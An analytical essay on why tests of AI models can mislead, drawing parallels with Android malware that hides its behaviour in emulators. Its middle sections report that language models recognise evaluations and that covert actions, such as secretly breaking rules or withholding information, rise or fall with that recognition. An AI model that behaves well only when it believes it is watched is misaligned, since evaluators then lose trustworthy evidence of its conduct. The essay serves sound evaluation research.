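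In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether such models help beginners with actual laboratory work. They randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including o3. They had chosen the models for their scores on biology benchmarks, including the Virology Capabilities Test, and used them without safety classifiers.

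The participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Their only training was in safety and how to use language models. Four of the 77 people with language models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

The trial can't establish that the benchmark fails to predict anything useful. So few people finished that the 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The language models could have more than doubled the chance of success or cut it to about a quarter. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%. At the rate they saw in the internet group, they had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. By the standard formula, an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%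 would require roughly 300 people in each group.

Other results point to a modest benefit. The group with language models did better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further at 21 of 22 monitored steps. In a statistical model that pools all the tasks, the estimated improvement on a typical task is a factor of 1.4, but the range of 0.74 to 2.62 includes 1, which would mean no improvement. Hong and colleagues chose this pooled analysis after the experiment, so it deserves less weight than the comparison they registered in advance.

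The models may have helped so little despite their high scores because experts write the benchmark questions in technical language, whereas a beginner may not know what to ask or how to recognise a wrong answer. In one task, the models often suggested incorrect DNA sequences and materials. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, which makes sense for skills that are easier to show than to describe.

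Another explanation, from Hong and colleagues, is that the participants didn't use the models as well as they could have. Two fifths of those with access never uploaded an image for a model to examine. But heavier users did no better at growing cells, so more use alone evidently wasn't enough.

People who read a benchmark score as a forecast of laboratory success will overestimate what a beginner can do with a model. The trial may understate what a skilled user could do with a later model, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as an estimate of the worst case. But the trial was easier than a real project, because it supplied the laboratory and materials and let participants do the steps separately.

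### Malware that recognises an emulator

All these tests rely on the subject behaving the same way in a test as in use, but some Android malware behaves differently. Analysts often run suspicious apps in an emulator, a program that imitates a phone. According to *Enter Sandbox* (2014), Google introduced an emulator-based system, Bouncer, in February 2012 to check apps submitted to its store. Malware developers responded by writing apps that detect emulators and hide their harmful behaviour in them.

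An emulator can be easy to detect. It may report a device number of all zeros, which no real phone has, and the Pincer malware family checks for this. *Glassbox* (2016) cites about 10,000 known signs of emulation, concludes that trying to make an emulator look real is probably a waste of time, and proposes running apps on real phones instead.

*EMULATOR vs REAL PHONE* (Alzaylaee, Yerima and Sezer, 2017) compared running apps on a phone and in an emulator, using 1,222 malware samples and as many harmless apps. On the phone, 98.6% of the malware ran successfully, compared with 76.8% in the emulator. The gap was even larger for the harmless apps (90% and 64%), which have little reason to hide. Most of the failures therefore probably came from features that the emulator lacked, rather than from evasion.

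For apps that ran on both the phone and the emulator, most of the classifiers did somewhat better with data from the phone. Malware hiding its behavior in the emulator would explain the difference, but so would poorer recording there. A call that loads one type of code appeared in 209 apps on the phone and in none in the emulator. The experiment shows that the test environment affects what a detector can learn, but it doesn't show how much malware hides its behavior.

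Suppose a system recognises a share $r$ of its tests. Let $b_r$ be its rate of bad behaviour when it recognises the test and $b_u$ its rate otherwise. The measured rate is then

$$b_{\text{test}} = r\,b_r + (1-r)\,b_u$$

Suppose the system misbehaves 5% of the time in use but never in tests it recognises, so $b_r$ is zero. The measured rate would be 4% if it recognised one test in five and 0.5% if it recognised nine in ten. A developer who saw this fall could conclude that the system's behaviour had improved when it had only become better at recognising tests.

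### Language models that recognise a test

Researchers call a language model's ability to tell a test from real use evaluation awareness. Models can develop it without being programmed to, because their training data include many descriptions of tests and artificial scenarios often look artificial. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to classify 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.83, which means it would rate a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one 83% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%.

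That experiment asked the models directly, so it measures whether they can recognise a test when prompted. In September 2025, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, and OpenAI published measurements of how often models mention being tested without being asked. During an experimental OpenAI training run, the share of tests in which the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated rose from 2% to 20.6%.

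The same study has the best early evidence that this affects behaviour. Covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or withholding information from the user, became more frequent when the researchers removed the idea of a test from the models' reasoning, and rarer when they strengthened it. Training designed to prevent covert actions reduced o3's rate from 13% to 0.4%, but some of the improvement may be due to the model recognising that it was being tested.

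Even if models never took covert actions in tests they recognised, a rise in recognition from 2% to 20.6% would, by the formula, lower the measured rate of covert actions by only roughly 19%, from 13% to about 10.5%. That is too small to explain most of the fall to 0.4%. But the estimate counts only recognition that models state, and a model may respond to signs of a test without mentioning them.

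In early 2026, Apollo Research stopped testing early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 because the model mentioned being evaluated so often that Apollo thought its tests would provide little evidence about how the model behaves in use without many further experiments. Apollo had found no flagrant misbehaviour. Good behaviour in a test the model recognises shows that it can tell what its developers want, but is only weak evidence that it will behave well in conversations it takes to be real.

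Android malware analysts could replace the emulator with a real phone, but AI developers can only partly apply this remedy. They can build tests from real conversations, and Anthropic checks its misuse classifiers on real traffic, but nobody can responsibly test whether a model would do serious harm by giving it a real opportunity to do so.

### Safety scores that track capability

A test of good behaviour can also measure something other than behaviour. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) examines whether safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is. The title refers to presenting a general improvement in capability as progress on safety.

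Ren and colleagues first collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 ordinary benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. Let $B_{ij}$ be model $i$'s score on benchmark $j$, rescaled so that every benchmark has the same mean and spread. They combined the scores into one number per model:

$$c_i = \sum_j w_j B_{ij}$$

The weights $w_j$, found by principal component analysis, make the models' totals $c_i$ differ as much as possible. These totals captured about 71% of the variation in the scores. The study then ranked the models by $c_i$ and by each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always means safer, and computed the correlation between the two rankings.

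| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Judging everyday moral questions | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Conversation, as people or models rate it | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of different groups | 0.33 |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
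| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harm and power-seeking in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion back | −0.67 |

For comparison, the ordinary benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.68 on average. A test with discriminant validity should agree less with tests of other things, and by that standard TruthfulQA is hard to distinguish from a capability benchmark. It is meant to test truthfulness, but a model can do well on it just by knowing more.

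Ren and colleagues call the last two correlations low because a model can't score better on those tests through greater capability alone. That is right for their purpose, but a correlation of −0.67 is still a strong relation to capability. It is also worrying, because the more capable models of the time agreed with users more.

These figures are now out of date, and they were imprecise to begin with. With 26 models, a correlation of 0.8 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 0.9, and a correlation of 0.33 has one of roughly zero to 0.6. Several models also came from the same families, so they weren't independent. The sample ranged from very small models to much larger ones, and the correlations might be weaker among leading models alone.

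A property can improve with capability and still matter for safety, which is a good reply to Ren and colleagues' suspicion of benchmarks that correlate highly with capability. A medical chatbot that makes fewer factual errors is safer for patients, even if the only reason is that it knows more medicine. The correlation undermines the narrower claim that a developer made the model safer by some means other than making it more capable. To support that claim, a developer would need to compare versions of about equal capability, with and without the safety measure. A low correlation also proves little, as Ren and colleagues say, because a test full of random errors would have one too.

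OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra as better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, based on OpenAI's own tests. Astra is also much more capable, so readers would need to know how much capability affects the test results before they could tell whether alignment had improved.

### No population of tasks

Safety tests share several faults with tests of Android malware detectors. The comparison fails first on sampling. Android researchers disagree about whether malware makes up 10% or 0.8% of apps, but they can say which apps they mean and draw a random sample of them. Nobody has a list of the tasks people may give a general model, or an agreed way to weight those tasks.

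A model's score depends heavily on the mix of tasks in the test. A model that solves 90% of short tasks and 10% of long ones scores 50% on a test with equal numbers of each, but 74% if four fifths of the tasks are short. For an app store, somebody could determine the right mix by counting apps, but there is no equivalent set of tasks to count for a general model.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) limits its claim to tasks that resemble those in its test suite. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at such tasks when they take an expert 16 minutes. It also points out that the estimates for the strongest models depend on only six tasks of eight hours or more.

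Even a perfect random sample of tasks would be a poor test of dangerous abilities, because an attacker chooses the task. If a model fails at 99% of possible attacks, the attacker needs to find the other 1%, which barely affects an average over all attacks. Claims about ordinary behaviour are closer to the Android case, because a model's real conversations are a population that can be sampled, though usually only the developer has access to them.

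### Scores that are too low

The main faults in tests of Android malware detectors raised scores, so critics could usually assume that a realistic test would lower them. A poor test of a language model can also hide an ability if the researcher writes a weak prompt, provides poor tools or stops the model too early. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the ARC-AGI-3 games nearly tripled when OpenAI changed two settings.

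AISI's limits on how many tokens a model may use work the same way. For its 16-minute estimate, AISI allowed each model 2.5 million tokens per task, a limit it says understates what models can do. It keeps the limit because the leading models otherwise succeed too often for it to calculate how long a task they can manage. GPT-5.5 had sometimes failed on one long task, the only one, and solved it every time without the limit. On the cyber ranges, the limit was 100 million tokens, and AISI expected performance to keep improving with more.

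Which kind of error is dangerous depends on the claim:

| What the test measures | Error that gives false reassurance | Possible causes |
|---|---|---|
| A malware detector's success | Score too high | Random splits, duplicates, too much malware |
| A model's dangerous ability | Score too low | Weak prompts or tools, small budgets, tests that reject correct answers |
| A model's good behaviour in use | Score too high | Recognised tests, only familiar attacks |

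Contamination and undefended networks both tend to make a dangerous ability look greater than it is. This is a fault in a benchmark, but in a safety test it is less harmful than underestimating the ability. The same limits that weaken the successes in AISI's tests as evidence of real attacks would make a failure more informative. If a model with good tools and a large budget can't take over an undefended network in many attempts, it is unlikely to take over a defended one.

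### Developers who test their own models

OpenAI based its judgement that GPT-6 Astra might be at the Critical level on its own evaluation, which combined public and private benchmarks with expert assessments. The teams that built Drebin and MaMaDroid also published the first scores for their detectors, but Pendlebury's group could then rebuild Drebin from its description and run it on other apps without anyone's consent. Outsiders can't check Astra this way because nobody can rebuild it from a description. With ordinary access, they also can't turn off its safeguards to test the model without them.

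A developer has an interest in a favourable result, although OpenAI's warning about Astra was inconvenient for a company preparing to release it. A more ordinary problem is that the developer also chooses the tests. OpenAI says one set of tests checks that Astra resists jailbreaks found in earlier rounds. These tests help catch old weaknesses that return, but a high pass rate is weak evidence that Astra resists new jailbreaks, much as detecting known malware families is weak evidence that a detector will catch new ones. OpenAI also ran new rounds of automated attacks and had outsiders look for jailbreaks, which is closer to training a malware detector on old apps and testing it on new ones.

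Outside testers such as AISI and METR only partly solve the problem. AISI can test models with their filters turned off because developers trust it with that access, and METR needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol. So an independent re-test of a leading model still depends on cooperation from the company whose claims it is meant to check.
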